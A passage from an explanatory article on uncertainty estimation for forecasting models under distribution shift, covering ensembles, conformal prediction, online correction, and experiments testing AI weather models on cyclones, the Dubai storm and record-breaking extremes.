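Other models estimate the spread separately for each input. Some networks, for example, output a probability distribution, as probabilistic weather models do. These models fit the spread to the training data, as they do the forecast, so outside that data both depend on the model's form. A random forest that builds its interval from the training outcomes in its final groups cannot set an upper limit above the largest training outcome, which is 20 in the tank example.

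### Ensembles that agree on a wrong answer

Another approach is to train several models and use their disagreement as a measure of uncertainty. The networks in a deep ensemble have the same design and training data, and differ only in their random starting weights and the order of the training cases. The hope is that training makes their predictions agree on familiar inputs but allows them to differ elsewhere.

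For M members with forecasts ŷᵢ and a mean forecast ȳ, the average squared error splits exactly into two parts:

(1/M) Σ (ŷᵢ − y)² = (ȳ − y)² + (1/M) Σ (ŷᵢ − ȳ)²

The last term is the disagreement, which a user can compute before the outcome is known. The term before it is the error that remains after averaging, which can be large even when the disagreement is tiny. Suppose three random forests fitted to the tank records predict 18.9, 19.0 and 19.1 at x = 15, and the true volume is 30. The squared error of their mean is 121, while the disagreement is 0.007. Adding more forests would not help, because they would have the same flat response. Adding the straight line, which predicts 30, and the Gaussian process, which predicts 10, would produce a wide spread.

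*Predictive Uncertainty for Neural CAE Surrogates* (2026), a paper on neural networks that replace engineering simulations, warns that highly correlated ensemble members give narrow uncertainty estimates even when their shared prediction is inaccurate. Developers therefore have to test whether the members' predictions diverge on unfamiliar inputs. Some evidence suggests that deliberately varying the members helps. According to the survey *Beyond Point Forecasts* (2026), Willard and Varadharajan compared six ways of building ensembles for hydrological forecasts and found that varying the input data and combining different models improved both accuracy and uncertainty estimates.

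*Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* (Ovadia, Nado and colleagues, 2019), the best-known early test, used image classifiers rather than forecasters. It distorted test images in 16 ways at five strengths and checked whether the networks' predicted probabilities still matched how often they were right. Rescaling the probabilities using held-out familiar images, a common method, worked well on ordinary test images, but the match got much worse as the distortion increased. On images from an entirely different collection, a digit classifier gave confident answers under most methods. Ensembles of ten networks did best under strong distortion, and five networks gave most of the benefit. Doubling the number of filters in a single network brought no comparable gain, so the advantage did not come from size alone. But the ensembles' probabilities also became less reliable as the distortion increased.

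Ensembles did fairly well in a more recent test on forecasts. McAfee and Barnes (2025), in *Am I Confused or Is This Confusing?*, trained 100 networks to predict El Niño and La Niña, the warm and cool phases of the tropical Pacific, up to 24 months ahead. The networks received three months of sea-surface temperature, ocean heat content and wind data from a climate model's simulations. One ensemble learned only from the simulated years 1850 to 1949, then made forecasts for separate simulations running to 2098. As simulated climate change altered the inputs, the networks' errors and their disagreement grew together. But the average of the uncertainties that the individual networks predicted became less reliable.

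Networks with the same design and data therefore sometimes disagree when they are wrong. But the outcomes in this test came from the same climate model as the training data, and the inputs changed gradually over decades. Disagreement also cannot detect a pure concept shift, in which the relationship between inputs and outcomes changes but the distribution of inputs does not, because it is measured from the inputs alone.

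### Conformal prediction and exchangeable cases

Conformal prediction, a method that Vladimir Vovk and colleagues pioneered in the 1990s, sets the width from a forecaster's errors on cases kept out of the fitting. It works with any forecaster and does not assume that the model is correct. The most practical version is split conformal prediction:

1. Fit the forecaster to one part of the past cases.
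2. Use it to predict n other past cases, the calibration cases, and record the absolute errors |y − ŷ|.
3. Choose the acceptable miss rate α and compute k = (1 − α)(n + 1), rounded up.
4. Sort the errors and call the k-th smallest q. If k is greater than n, q is infinite.
5. Give each new case the interval ŷ ± q.

Suppose the ice-cream kiosk has nine calibration days, on which its forecasts were off by 2, 3, 5, 6, 8, 10, 11, 15 and 24 ice creams. For an 80% interval, α is 0.2 and k is 0.8 × 10 = 8. The eighth smallest error is 15, so a forecast of 200 gets the interval 185 to 215. A 95% interval would require a tenth error, and there are only nine, so it would be infinitely wide. A finite 95% interval requires at least 19 calibration days.

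The guarantee assumes that the new day's error and the nine old ones are exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of the ten is equally probable. The new error then has probability 8/10 of being among the eight smallest, in which case it is no larger than 15. Only this step needs exchangeability, and it fails under a distribution shift. If a rival opens across the road and sales fall from 200 to 100, each new day's error will be about 100, larger than all nine old errors, so the interval will miss every day.

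Even without a shift, the 80% coverage is an average over all days. The interval could miss on all of the hottest days and still reach 80% if it covered enough of the others. In this version the width is also the same for every input, familiar or not. Some versions calibrate an interval whose width varies with the input, but outside the calibration data that variation depends on another fitted model.

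Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues (2019), in *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift*, measured how far coverage can fall under a moderate shift. Using 1,503 measurements, they built 90% intervals around a linear regression that predicted aerofoil noise from five variables. When the test cases came from the same distribution as the calibration cases, the intervals contained 90.2% of outcomes on average. The team then created a pure covariate shift by redrawing the test cases so that some values of two predictors became more common, and coverage fell to 82.2%.

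### Weighting past errors to match the new inputs

Tibshirani and colleagues' remedy gives more weight to calibration errors from inputs that are more common under the new conditions. The weight is the likelihood ratio

w(x) = p_new(x) / p_old(x)

where p_old and p_new are the densities of the inputs before and after the shift. Each calibration case receives the share w(xᵢ) / (Σ w(xⱼ) + w(x)) of the total weight, where the sum runs over the calibration cases and x is the new input. The remaining share, w(x) / (Σ w(xⱼ) + w(x)), goes to an error of infinity, which stands in for the unknown error of the new case. The method then chooses the smallest q for which the errors up to q hold at least 1 − α of the weight.

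For the kiosk, suppose the three largest errors came from hot days and the other six from mild days. Suppose also that hot days made up a third of past days but will make up two thirds of the coming summer. Each hot day then has a weight of (2/3)/(1/3) = 2, and each mild day has a weight of (1/3)/(2/3) = 0.5. The nine calibration weights add up to 9, and a new hot day adds 2, for a total of 11. Errors up to 15 account for 7/11 of the weight, or 64%, and errors up to 24 account for 9/11, or 82%, so the 80% interval widens from 200 ± 15 to 200 ± 24.

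With the correct weights, average coverage in the aerofoil test returned to 90.8%, but coverage varied more between trials because a few heavily weighted cases determined the width of the intervals. A common estimate of the effective number of cases is (Σ w)² / Σ w². For the kiosk this is 81/13.5, so the nine days count as six.

*Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) states that this correction requires the change to be a pure covariate shift and the developer to know the likelihood ratio. In practice, developers usually have to estimate the ratio from samples of old and new inputs. A further condition, which *KMM-CP* (2026) also lists, is that the new inputs must not fall where the old distribution has zero probability.

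That last condition rules out the inputs for which a user most needs a warning. The rarer a new input is among past cases, the larger its weight. If the kiosk's new day had a weight of 3 and the calibration weights still added up to 9, the infinite error would hold 25% of the total, more than the 20% allowed, and the interval would be infinitely wide. If past days had no chance of reaching 38 °C, p_old is zero there and the ratio is undefined. An infinite interval would at least warn the user, but a ratio estimated from data can be finite even where there are no past cases, and the resulting interval then looks normal even though it has no guarantee.

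### Adjusting the interval after each miss

Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, proposed a method that needs no likelihood ratio and also responds to concept shift. It replaces the fixed miss rate α with a working value α(t), which it updates after each outcome:

α(t+1) = α(t) + γ(α − err(t))

The term err(t) is 1 if the outcome fell outside the interval and 0 if inside. A miss lowers α(t), so the next interval uses a larger calibration error. A hit raises α(t) slightly. The step size γ sets how quickly the interval's width responds, and a large γ makes the width fluctuate more.

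With a target of α = 0.1 and γ = 0.02, each miss changes α(t) by 0.02 × (0.1 − 1) = −0.018, and each hit by +0.002. Starting from 0.1, six straight misses give 0.082, 0.064, 0.046, 0.028, 0.010 and −0.008. A negative α(t) means a target coverage above 100%, so the interval becomes unbounded and contains every possible outcome. Each day is then a hit until α(t), rising by 0.002 a day, reaches zero four days later.

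When α(t) is zero, the interval uses the largest calibration error. If the errors since the shift are all larger than that and the calibration cases stay the same, the next outcome falls outside the interval and α(t) drops to −0.018. The next nine intervals are unbounded, so they contain the outcome, but the finite interval after them misses again. Coverage is then nine days in every ten, exactly the 90% the user asked for, although no finite interval ever contains the outcome. To avoid this, developers can add recent errors to the calibration cases, and Gibbs and Candès recommend regular re-estimation.

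Their guarantee holds for any sequence of outcomes. After T forecasts, the share of misses differs from α by at most

(max(α(1), 1 − α(1)) + γ) / (γT)

With the values above, this is 46/T. After 100 forecasts, the share of misses could still be as high as 56%. Guaranteeing a share within one percentage point of 10% takes 4,600 forecasts, or more than 12 years of daily forecasts. These figures are for the worst case, and typical behaviour can be much better.

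The guarantee does not cover the first day of a shift. That day's interval depends on α(t), which reflects only earlier outcomes, so it is as wide as it would have been without the shift. A miss on the first day can widen the second day's interval at the earliest. If the forecaster predicts a week ahead, it issues six more daily forecasts before anyone knows of the first miss.

Gibbs and Candès tested the method on the daily volatility of 12 stocks, with 90% intervals and γ = 0.005. They show four stocks for which a fixed α clearly failed, including the mortgage company Fannie Mae during the 2008 financial crisis. With the adaptive rule, coverage stayed within the range expected from random misses at a 10% rate. But each coverage figure is an average over 500 trading days, so a bad first week would hardly affect it.

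They also derived a bound on coverage over shorter periods. A follow-up, *Conformal Inference for Online Prediction with Arbitrary Distribution Shifts* (2022), acknowledges that this bound required three assumptions that cannot reasonably be expected to hold in practice, including that the size of the shift is known. The follow-up proves a bound without those assumptions, but it also applies only to average coverage over a period, not to coverage on a single day.

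### Correcting the forecast as outcomes arrive

Huang and colleagues correct the forecast at the centre of the interval, which the methods above leave unchanged. Their method, OMPB, keeps the trained forecaster fixed and adds a small layer that adjusts its output. The method updates this layer after each outcome arrives, with penalties for large changes and for poor performance on old data. A gate between 0 and 1 scales the correction, so the original forecast remains the default.

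Three forecasters trained on data from one electricity transformer in China were tested on another in a different region of the same province. The table shows how often their 95% prediction intervals contained the outcome.

| Forecaster | First transformer, original | Second transformer, original | Second transformer, with OMPB |
|---|---|---|---|
| TCN, a convolutional network | 81.9% | 11.5% | 93.4% |
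| Autoformer, an attention-based network | 80.3% | 38.8% | 95.0% |
| GPT4TS, an adapted language model | 83.9% | 63.9% | 94.2% |

Each original forecaster's interval was the same width at both transformers. The convolutional network's interval was 1.69 standardised units wide, so it reached 0.85 either side of the forecast. The average error at the second transformer was at least 2.5 at every horizon.

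OMPB's interval for this network was 2.16 wide, only 28% wider than the original, and was also the same width at both transformers. The recovery in coverage therefore came mainly from better forecasts. OMPB reduced the average error in forecasting the next 24 hours from 2.51 to 0.53. Coverage alone would have been a poor basis for comparing methods, because SOLID, an earlier method that adapts a forecaster using similar past windows, reached 99.6% coverage on the same network with intervals 56.6 wide.

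OMPB also computes a running warning score using the disagreement between sampled versions of the correction layer on recent inputs. The score's correlation with the average absolute error was 0.59 for the transformers, 0.51 for influenza and 0.24 for weather. The score leaves out concept shift, so it is not an upper limit on the error.

These coverage results assume that the outcome is known one step after the forecast, but a forecast of the next 96 hours cannot be fully checked until 96 hours later. Huang and colleagues tested longer delays in three settings, and the table gives the mean absolute error in each. The influenza model was trained on data from before COVID-19 and then forecast the pandemic period, and the weather model was trained on Miami data and then forecast New York.

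| Test and horizon | Original forecaster | One-step delay | Delay of half the horizon | Delay of the full horizon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second transformer, 96 hours | 2.56 | 0.56 | 0.89 | 1.00 |
| Influenza, 48 weeks | 1.30 | 0.93 | 1.32 | 1.82 |
| New York weather, 96 hours | 0.97 | 0.43 | 0.59 | 1.07 |

When the delay was as long as the horizon, OMPB was still far better than the original forecaster for the transformer but worse in the other two settings. For New York, though, its average squared error was about half the original's, so it made fewer very large errors there. The delay test measured only forecast errors, so how reliable the intervals would be with such delays is unknown.

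## Weather models tested on storms removed from their training data

A forecaster can make large errors in new conditions because its training data contain no similar cases or because those conditions are harder to forecast. To separate the two causes, researchers can remove one kind of event from the training data and compare the resulting model with one trained on all the data. Both models forecast the same recorded events, so any difference in error comes from the missing kind of event, provided a further control rules out the smaller amount of data as a cause. Climate scientists have done this with tropical cyclones.

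### AI weather models and their training data

Physics-based weather models compute the future state of the atmosphere from equations of motion and energy. An AI weather model instead learns from past weather how one state of the atmosphere turns into the next. FourCastNet, developed by the chip company NVIDIA, describes the atmosphere by 20 variables, including winds and pressure, at each of about a million grid points. From the state x(t), a neural network M with fitted parameters θ computes the state six hours later:

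x(t + 6 h) = M(x(t), θ)

The output then becomes the next input, so a five-day forecast takes 20 steps. Once trained, these models run at least 10,000 times faster than physics-based ones, and the best are at least as accurate on many measures.

Most AI weather models learn from ERA5, a reanalysis produced by the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF). A reanalysis reconstructs past weather by combining old observations with a physics-based model, which fills in the places and times that nobody measured. *Artificial Intelligence Pathways from Weather to Climate* (Beucler, Neelin and colleagues, 2026) points out that AI weather models therefore still depend on physics-based ones for their training data and usually for the starting state of each forecast.

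Each FourCastNet input contains about 20 million numbers, but the model was trained on only about 54,000 states, so practically every new day falls outside the convex hull of its training data. Climate scientists instead speak of "gray swans", events that are physically possible but so rare that the record contains none.

### Removing the strongest cyclones

Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?*, created artificial gray swans for FourCastNet. They measured a cyclone's strength by its lowest sea-level air pressure, in hectopascals (hPa). Normal pressure is about 1,013 hPa, and stronger cyclones have lower pressure at their centres. In ERA5, a tropical pressure below 988 hPa corresponds roughly to a Category 3, 4 or 5 cyclone, the top three levels of the usual scale. The team prepared five versions of the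 1979–2015 training data.

| Version | States removed from the training data |
|---|---|
| Full | None |
| No strong cyclones | All with a pressure below 988 hPa anywhere in the tropics, a quarter of the data |
| Random | The same number, chosen at random from states without a strong cyclone |
| No strong Pacific cyclones | Those with a pressure below 988 hPa in the tropical Western Pacific |
| No strong Atlantic cyclones | Those with a pressure below 988 hPa in the tropical North Atlantic |

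The random version has the same size and balance of seasons as the version without strong cyclones, so if only the model trained without strong cyclones fails, the smaller dataset is not the reason.

The team trained five models on each version, each with different random starting weights, for 25 in all. They tested the models on 20 cyclones from 2018 to 2023 that they counted as Category 5 because the pressure in ERA5 stayed below 970 hPa for at least 12 hours. Each model forecast each storm from 51 slightly different starting states, so the five models for each version produced 255 forecasts per storm.

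### Hurricane Lee and the stall near 980 hPa

In September 2023, Hurricane Lee's winds strengthened by 140 km/h in 24 hours. The full and random versions forecast this fairly well, though about a day late, and almost all of their forecasts showed the pressure falling below 970 hPa. Every forecast from the version trained without strong cyclones showed Lee weakening at first and then slowly strengthening again. Its pressure stayed above 980 hPa for all five days in these forecasts, but fell to about 960 hPa in ERA5. The paper describes the storm in these forecasts as Category 3 and a SIAM News article by Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues describes it as Category 2, either of which would have led people on the coast to prepare for a much weaker storm than Lee.

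The other storms followed the same pattern. When forecasts started a day before a storm's pressure reached 988 hPa, the version without strong cyclones had some skill on the first day. The predicted strengthening then slowed sharply, and the typical forecast barely went below 980 hPa. When forecasts started a day after the storm passed 988 hPa, the starting state was already outside the training data, and the model predicted that the storm would weaken. A few forecasts reached 970 hPa, but only because the model had become numerically unstable.

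Neither differences among the forecasts nor the usual accuracy scores would have revealed this error. Five separately trained networks, each started from 51 different states, all missed Lee's intensification. The version trained without strong cyclones was about as accurate as the others on global weather, tropical weather and Category 1 and 2 storms. It also predicted the paths of the Category 5 storms about as well, because a cyclone's path depends largely on large-scale winds, which are not rare.

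The design of the test may exaggerate the stall. The last stage of training uses the two states that follow each input, so the team also removed the two states before each one below 988 hPa. The training data therefore lacks storms that were about to cross the threshold but keeps equally strong storms that were about to weaken. A model fitted to this data would learn that storms near 988 hPa usually stop strengthening. Any historical dataset has a similar bias near its strongest storm, because no storm in it becomes stronger than that, but a cut at 988 hPa affects far more storms.

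### Strong storms in the wrong and the right places

The reduced training data still included many pressures far below 988 hPa, because the team had removed them only from the tropics and storms in the middle latitudes often reach them. If the model only needed examples of very low pressure, those storms would have provided them.

Storms in the middle latitudes did not help the model forecast strong tropical cyclones because they are a different kind of storm. Tropical cyclones draw their energy from heat released by condensing water vapour, and their strongest winds blow close to the centre. Mid-latitude storms draw theirs from the contrast between warm and cold air. In the tropics, wind speed rises sharply as pressure falls below 1,000 hPa. In the middle latitudes the link is much looser, and very low pressure often occurs with light winds. The model receives all the variables together,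 so a strong tropical cyclone was a new combination of them, even though the training data included central pressures as low.

The warm January day at the mountain hotel was the same kind of case. A Mahalanobis distance computed from tropical pressures and winds might have flagged the cyclones, but the experiment did not test a warning of this kind.

Training on strong tropical cyclones from another ocean helped the model predict strengthening. The version trained without strong Pacific cyclones predicted that every Pacific test storm would strengthen, whether the forecast started early or late, and many of its forecasts reached pressures well below 970 hPa. It did about as well as the full version on three of the 13 Pacific storms. The version trained without strong Atlantic cyclones also predicted that all the Atlantic storms would strengthen. Sun and colleagues found this surprising because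 the inputs implicitly contain the location, so a network could have learned separate rules for each ocean.

Both versions were still less accurate than the full one. Sun and colleagues suggest that this may be because these versions had fewer strong storms to learn from. That is plausible for the Pacific, which accounted for about half of the strong cyclones, but less so for the Atlantic, which accounted for only about 9% of the removed states. The model may therefore learn some things about strong cyclones that are specific to one ocean.

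### Wind and pressure out of balance

A possible explanation for the failure is that the model never learned the physics of cyclones. Sun and colleagues tested this with the gradient-wind balance, which links a cyclone's winds to its pressure. Above the lowest layer of the atmosphere, the pressure difference pulls air towards the centre, while the centrifugal and Coriolis forces push it outwards. When these forces balance,

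g · ∂Z/∂r = V²/r + f · V

Here V is the wind speed around the centre, r is the distance from the centre, and g is the acceleration due to gravity. Z is the height at which the air has a given pressure, and f is the Coriolis parameter, which depends on latitude. At 20° north, f is about 0.00005 per second. For a wind of 50 metres per second at 50 km from the centre, the right side is 0.05 + 0.0025 = 0.0525. Dividing by g shows that the pressure surface must rise about 5.4 metres for every kilometre further out.

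The Category 5 storms in ERA5 satisfied this balance at all distances. In the forecasts, it broke down within about 200 km of the centre, in both the full version and the one trained without strong cyclones. Any difference between the two versions was within the range of uncertainty.

The full version forecast the intensification fairly well without the balance, so the lack of balance cannot be the main reason the reduced version failed. Sun and colleagues conclude that the main cause was a lack of training cases of comparable strength, and that enforcing the balance might not help. Similarly, forcing Frame and colleagues' flood model to conserve water did not improve its forecasts of rare floods. Some other physical constraint could still help in either case. GlobeNewswire's *Can AI Accurately Predict Weather?* (2026) describes a later finding that adding as few as five simulated extremes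 to the training data can substantially improve forecasts, which fits Sun and colleagues' conclusion about training cases.

### The Dubai storm of April 2024

Later work extended the finding about other oceans to rainfall. *AI Weather Models Can Predict Unprecedented Extreme Events*, an October 2026 report from the University of Chicago's Institute for Climate and Sustainable Growth, attributes forecasts of unprecedented events to learning from other regions. An earlier paper, *Predicting Beyond Training Data via Extrapolation versus Translocation* (Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues, 2025), examined one case in detail, the storm that flooded Dubai on 16 April 2024. Dubai received 142 mm of rain that day and the city of Al Ain received 254 mm (Abdulla, 2026, *UAE's record-breaking rainfall in April 2024*).

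In ERA5, which averages rain over larger areas, the peak around Dubai was 60 mm in 12 hours. The highest value there between 1979 and 2021 was 33 mm. The researchers compared the AI models GraphCast (from Google DeepMind), AIFS (from ECMWF), and FuXi. Five days ahead, GraphCast and AIFS predicted a peak of more than 50 mm, far above anything in their training data for the area. Eight days ahead, GraphCast predicted more than 40 mm. FuXi got the time and place right, but its five-day forecast peaked at only about 25 mm.

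Physics-based forecasts of the storm were also good. ECMWF compared its physics-based ensemble with an early ensemble version of AIFS. The average rainfall forecast for Dubai was similar in both from 12 April onwards, but AIFS predicted less rain in earlier forecasts.

The wind and humidity around Dubai were each just within their local range, but together they carried more moisture northwards than on any day in the area's training data. Elsewhere between 20° and 50° north, the training data contained many winter storms of the same type with at least as much rain, up to 126 mm in 12 hours. Sun and colleagues therefore distinguish between extrapolating from weaker storms near Dubai and learning from equally strong storms elsewhere, which they call translocation.

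To tell these apart, they trained GraphCast further on altered data. They capped the rainfall of similar storms outside the Dubai area at 30 mm in 12 hours and left the Dubai data unchanged. GraphCast's forecast for Dubai then fell to slightly above 30 mm. The cap should have made no difference if the model had extrapolated from local storms. It still predicted the storm's winds and pressure patterns correctly, and its global accuracy barely changed.

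This is good evidence that what GraphCast learns about rain elsewhere affects its forecast for Dubai, but weaker evidence that the model could not have extrapolated. The cyclone experiment removed strong storms, while this one kept them and gave them false rainfall totals. GraphCast learned from the altered data that even a very moist storm brings no more than 30 mm. Testing it without the strong storms would have required training it from scratch, which the team considered too expensive.

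Other evidence suggests that weather models extrapolate poorly. The team picked the five heaviest rainfalls from storms of this type in 2020–2023, each with at least 90 mm in 12 hours. GraphCast's five-day forecasts reached only 30 to 60 mm, although its training data included stronger cases. A model that underestimates events within its training range is unlikely to do well on more extreme ones.

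Part of that underestimate comes from uncertainty about the storm's position rather than its rarity. Suppose 90 mm of rain will fall on one of three neighbouring towns, each equally likely. The forecast with the lowest expected squared error is 30 mm for all three, which is too low for the town that gets the storm. Longer forecasts are smoothed more because the storm's position is less certain. This smoothing probably explains much of FuXi's error, since its forecast one day ahead peaked at 44 mm, well above the local record. The objection applies less to the cyclone experiment, because the versions it compared had the same design and training objective.

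Warnings based on distance from the training data could have failed in both cases. A distance computed from local training data would have flagged two good forecasts of the Dubai storm, which was far outside those data. The cyclones were within the global range of pressure, so a check on that variable alone would have missed a bad forecast. For a model trained on the whole world, a useful warning would have to compare a storm with others of the same type, wherever they occurred. The review *Comparing Data-Driven and Numerical Weather Prediction Forecasts of Extreme Weather* (2026) also cautions that a local record may not be unprecedented in a global model's training data.

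### Forecasts from colder and warmer climates

Climate change shifts ordinary weather as well as extremes. In *Robustness of AI-based weather forecasts in a changing climate*, Rackow, Koldunov and colleagues (2024) tested how well AIFS, GraphCast and Huawei's Pangu-Weather forecast in colder and warmer climates. They made a ten-day forecast from every day of 1955, 2023 and 2049. The world was about 1.4 °C colder in 1955 than in 2023. The weather for 2049 came from a physics-based climate simulation in which the world was about 1.5 °C warmer than in 2023.

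All three models remained skilful. Their errors in forecasting temperature near the ground were about as large for 2049 as for 2023, and somewhat larger for 1955. But the global average temperature in their forecasts drifted over ten days. The table shows the approximate drift relative to the reference data.

| Starting year | AIFS | GraphCast | Pangu-Weather |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1955 | +0.3 °C | +0.3 °C | −0.3 °C |
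| 2023 | about 0 | about 0 | −0.3 °C |
| 2049 | −0.4 °C | about 0 | −0.7 °C |

AIFS warmed the colder world and cooled the warmer one, moving both towards the climate of its training data. Pangu-Weather always cooled, usually by 0.3 °C. In 2049 it cooled by an extra 0.4 °C, the same extra cooling as AIFS. GraphCast's net change for 2049 was zero only because cooling over land cancelled warming over the tropical oceans. Over land, all three models cooled most where the simulated 2049 was much warmer than 2023.

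Some of the drift arose because the models do not receive predictors such as sea ice. In the Weddell Sea off Antarctica, where much of the ice had melted in the 2049 simulation, all three models cooled the air strongly, as if the ice were still there.

The good scores for 2049 should be treated with some caution because the forecasts were compared with a simulation. Its atmosphere came from ECMWF's physics-based model, which also produced data used to fine-tune AIFS and GraphCast. Rackow and colleagues attribute to this connection the fact that AIFS was more accurate in 2049 than in 2023 for the first two days of the forecast. The larger errors for 1955 may also have a cause other than the colder climate, since far fewer observations were available to determine that year's weather.

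These results are compatible with the cyclone experiment. A world 1.5 °C warmer probably still consists mostly of weather patterns that appear somewhere in the training data, so the models can forecast the next ten days well. The drift in each forecast is small but always in the same direction, so it matters more for climate projections than for tomorrow's weather. Errors on the rarest storms also have little effect on an average over all places and days.

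### How far the FourCastNet result applies

Sun and colleagues chose FourCastNet, a 2022 model, for the cyclone experiment partly because training it takes relatively little computing power. Each of the 25 models still took about a week to train on four high-end processors. Sun and colleagues expect newer models to share FourCastNet's inability to extrapolate, because those models also learn from past data to map one atmospheric state to the next. They also cite a study that found FourCastNet's cyclone forecasts comparable to those of newer models.

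There are also reasons to doubt that the FourCastNet results apply to other models. The team had to add random noise to FourCastNet's training inputs to keep its forecasts stable. In *MAUSAM* (2025), a comparison of AI models during the South Asian monsoon, FourCastNet was the only model to become unstable in runs of up to 90 days. Many newer models are also trained to produce a range of possible outcomes instead of a single forecast that minimises squared error, which reduces the smoothing. The FourCastNet experiment cannot show whether this helps them forecast storms stronger than any in their training data.

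The experiment also required a large jump, from Category 2 storms to Category 5. The released version of FourCastNet had Category 5 storms in its training data, so the result does not mean that it misses such storms. The risk of a similar failure comes from a storm much stronger than any in ERA5. The error could be much smaller for a storm only slightly stronger than those on record, since even the reduced model's forecasts went a few hectopascals past its training threshold.

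The result does show that a weather model can match other models on every routine score and still miss the strongest storms entirely. Testing a current model this way would require retraining it several times. Another test, which needs no retraining, uses events that broke records after the training period. *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat* (2026) uses this test and reports an advantage for newer AI models.

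## Record-breaking weather and the dispute over what the errors show

*Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes* (Zhang, Fischer and colleagues, 2026) used archived forecasts to test AI weather models on record-breaking weather around the world in 2018 and 2020. It concluded that the models have a structural problem with extrapolation. Two papers from October 2026 dispute that conclusion.

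### A record for every place and month

The team divided the world's land, leaving out Antarctica, into 244,450 grid cells of 0.25 degrees. For each cell s and calendar month m, the heat record is the highest temperature near the ground in the ERA5 reanalysis between 1979 and 2017:

r(s, m) = max x(s, t), over all times t in month m of those years

A later temperature is a heat record if it exceeds r(s, m). Cold records use the minimum instead, and wind records use the highest wind speed. In 2020, ERA5 contained 162,751 heat records, 32,991 cold records and 53,345 wind records.

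The team checked every cell at midnight and noon UTC, so a single heatwave that covers 100 cells for three days can produce as many as 600 heat records. Many records are also less extreme than they sound, since a temperature that breaks the January record might be ordinary in April. Even so, heat records made up only about 0.09% of the 179 million land cases that year.

Zhang and colleagues tested GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and FuXi, which each give a single forecast, against HRES, ECMWF's high-resolution physics-based forecast. Across all weather in 2020, GraphCast and FuXi had lower temperature errors than HRES at most lead times, and all three AI models had lower wind errors. For record-breaking heat, cold and wind, however, HRES had the lowest error at almost every lead time, and its advantage was largest in the shortest forecasts. The results for 2018 were similar.

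The AI models' errors also grew almost linearly with the margin by which a record was broken. Their forecasts were too cool for heat records, too warm for cold records and too calm for wind records. HRES underestimated heat and wind records only slightly, and its error on cold records hardly changed with the margin. The AI models predicted too few records and so missed many, while HRES predicted about the right number. Zhang and colleagues describe the pattern as an implicit cap near the most extreme training value, which would resemble the ceiling in the flood models.

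### The forecaster's dilemma

Choosing test cases by their outcome can reward bad forecasts. A forecaster who predicts a record every day never misses one, and a test restricted to record days leaves out the false alarms. Statisticians call this the forecaster's dilemma, because a forecaster can score better on such a test by exaggerating.

Zhang and colleagues were aware of the problem and also calculated precision, the share of predicted records that occurred, and recall, the share of actual records that the model predicted. HRES had a better trade-off between the two than any of the AI models.

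A further check selected cases by forecast instead of outcome. It included only cases in which both HRES and an operational version of GraphCast predicted a record, whether or not one occurred. Exaggerated forecasts gain no advantage in this test, because they bring false alarms into the sample. HRES still had the smaller errors. But the check covers only one AI model, and it leaves out every record that either model failed to predict.

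### Why an ideal average forecast is too low on extremes

Models such as GraphCast learn by minimising squared error, so their target is the conditional mean, the average of all outcomes that could follow from what is known now. In *Beyond the record*, Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues (2026) argue that such a forecast underpredicts events selected for being extreme, even if the model extrapolates perfectly.

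Suppose the temperature Y at some place has a normal distribution, standardised to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The ideal forecast μ is also normal and has a correlation of 0.9 with Y. Then

Y = μ + e, with Var(μ) = 0.81 and Var(e) = 0.19

where e is the part that nobody can predict. The forecast is unbiased in the sense that matters to a user: on days when it is 2.5, the outcomes average 2.5. But the average forecast on days with a given outcome y is

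E[μ | Y = y] = (Cov(μ, Y) / Var(Y)) · y = 0.81y

The average forecast is therefore 2.43 for an outcome of 3 and 3.24 for an outcome of 4. The shortfall grows linearly, from 0.57 to 0.76, even though the forecast has no cap. On days when the outcome reaches 3, the unpredictable part is usually high as well.

Multiplying every forecast by 1/0.81, or 1.23, removes the shortfall. The table compares the RMSE of this exaggerated forecast, the ideal forecast, and a random draw from the possible outcomes, which represents a single run of a perfect physics-based model.

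| Forecast | All days | Days with outcome 3 | Days with outcome 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal average | 0.44 | 0.69 | 0.86 |
| Ideal average × 1.23 | 0.48 | 0.48 | 0.48 |
| One random draw | 0.62 | 0.82 | 0.96 |

The exaggerated forecast is worse overall but much better on extreme days, and its error does not grow with the outcome. It would therefore score better on a test that included only record-breaking events.

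The effect does not depend on a normal distribution. Van Velthoven and colleagues show that, for any given forecast information, discarding the outcomes below a threshold raises the average of the rest but leaves the forecast unchanged. Raising the threshold either widens the gap between that average and the forecast or leaves it the same. Errors that grow with the record margin are therefore not enough to establish a cap.

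The same example explains the low number of predicted records. Averages vary less than outcomes, so the ideal forecast exceeds 3 only about a third as often as the temperature does. A random draw exceeds 3 exactly as often as the temperature does, and HRES similarly predicted about the right number of records.

It does not explain HRES's smaller errors on those records. On days with an outcome of 3, the random draw also averages 2.43, and its RMSE is higher than that of the ideal average. *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat*, the other October paper, says HRES has low error on records because a single run does not shrink towards the average. It reports that HRES was above the mean of ECMWF's ensemble in more than 80% of record cases. In the normal example, a random draw would be above the mean in only half of them. HRES must therefore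 have had better information, exaggerated extremes, or benefited from the way it was scored. The argument is also weakest for short forecasts. With a correlation of 0.99, the shortfall at an outcome of 3 is only 0.06, yet Zhang and colleagues found the largest gap in the shortest forecasts.

*The Recipe Matters More Than the Kitchen* (Garg, Gergel and colleagues, 2026), a theoretical paper, makes the broader claim that all data-driven weather models understate the most extreme values, an effect known as tail attenuation, and that this bias grows linearly with the margin above the record. The paper compares ten AI models on four extreme events, including the 2021 heatwave in the Pacific Northwest and that year's freeze in Texas, and finds such a linear bias.

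In the normal example, a perfect average and a single run of a perfect physics-based model also have a linear bias. Garg and colleagues deliberately left physics-based models out of their comparison, so their tests cannot show that the pattern is specific to learning from data. Some of their evidence suggests that the training objective is the cause. They cite an experiment in which changing only GraphCast's objective reduced the size of the smallest features it resolved from 1,250 km to 160 km. Over 15 days, most of the models trained on squared error lost 5% to 15% of the atmosphere's kinetic energy, while FourCastNet 3, whose training objective scores a range of outcomes, gained energy.

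### Two references for the same weather

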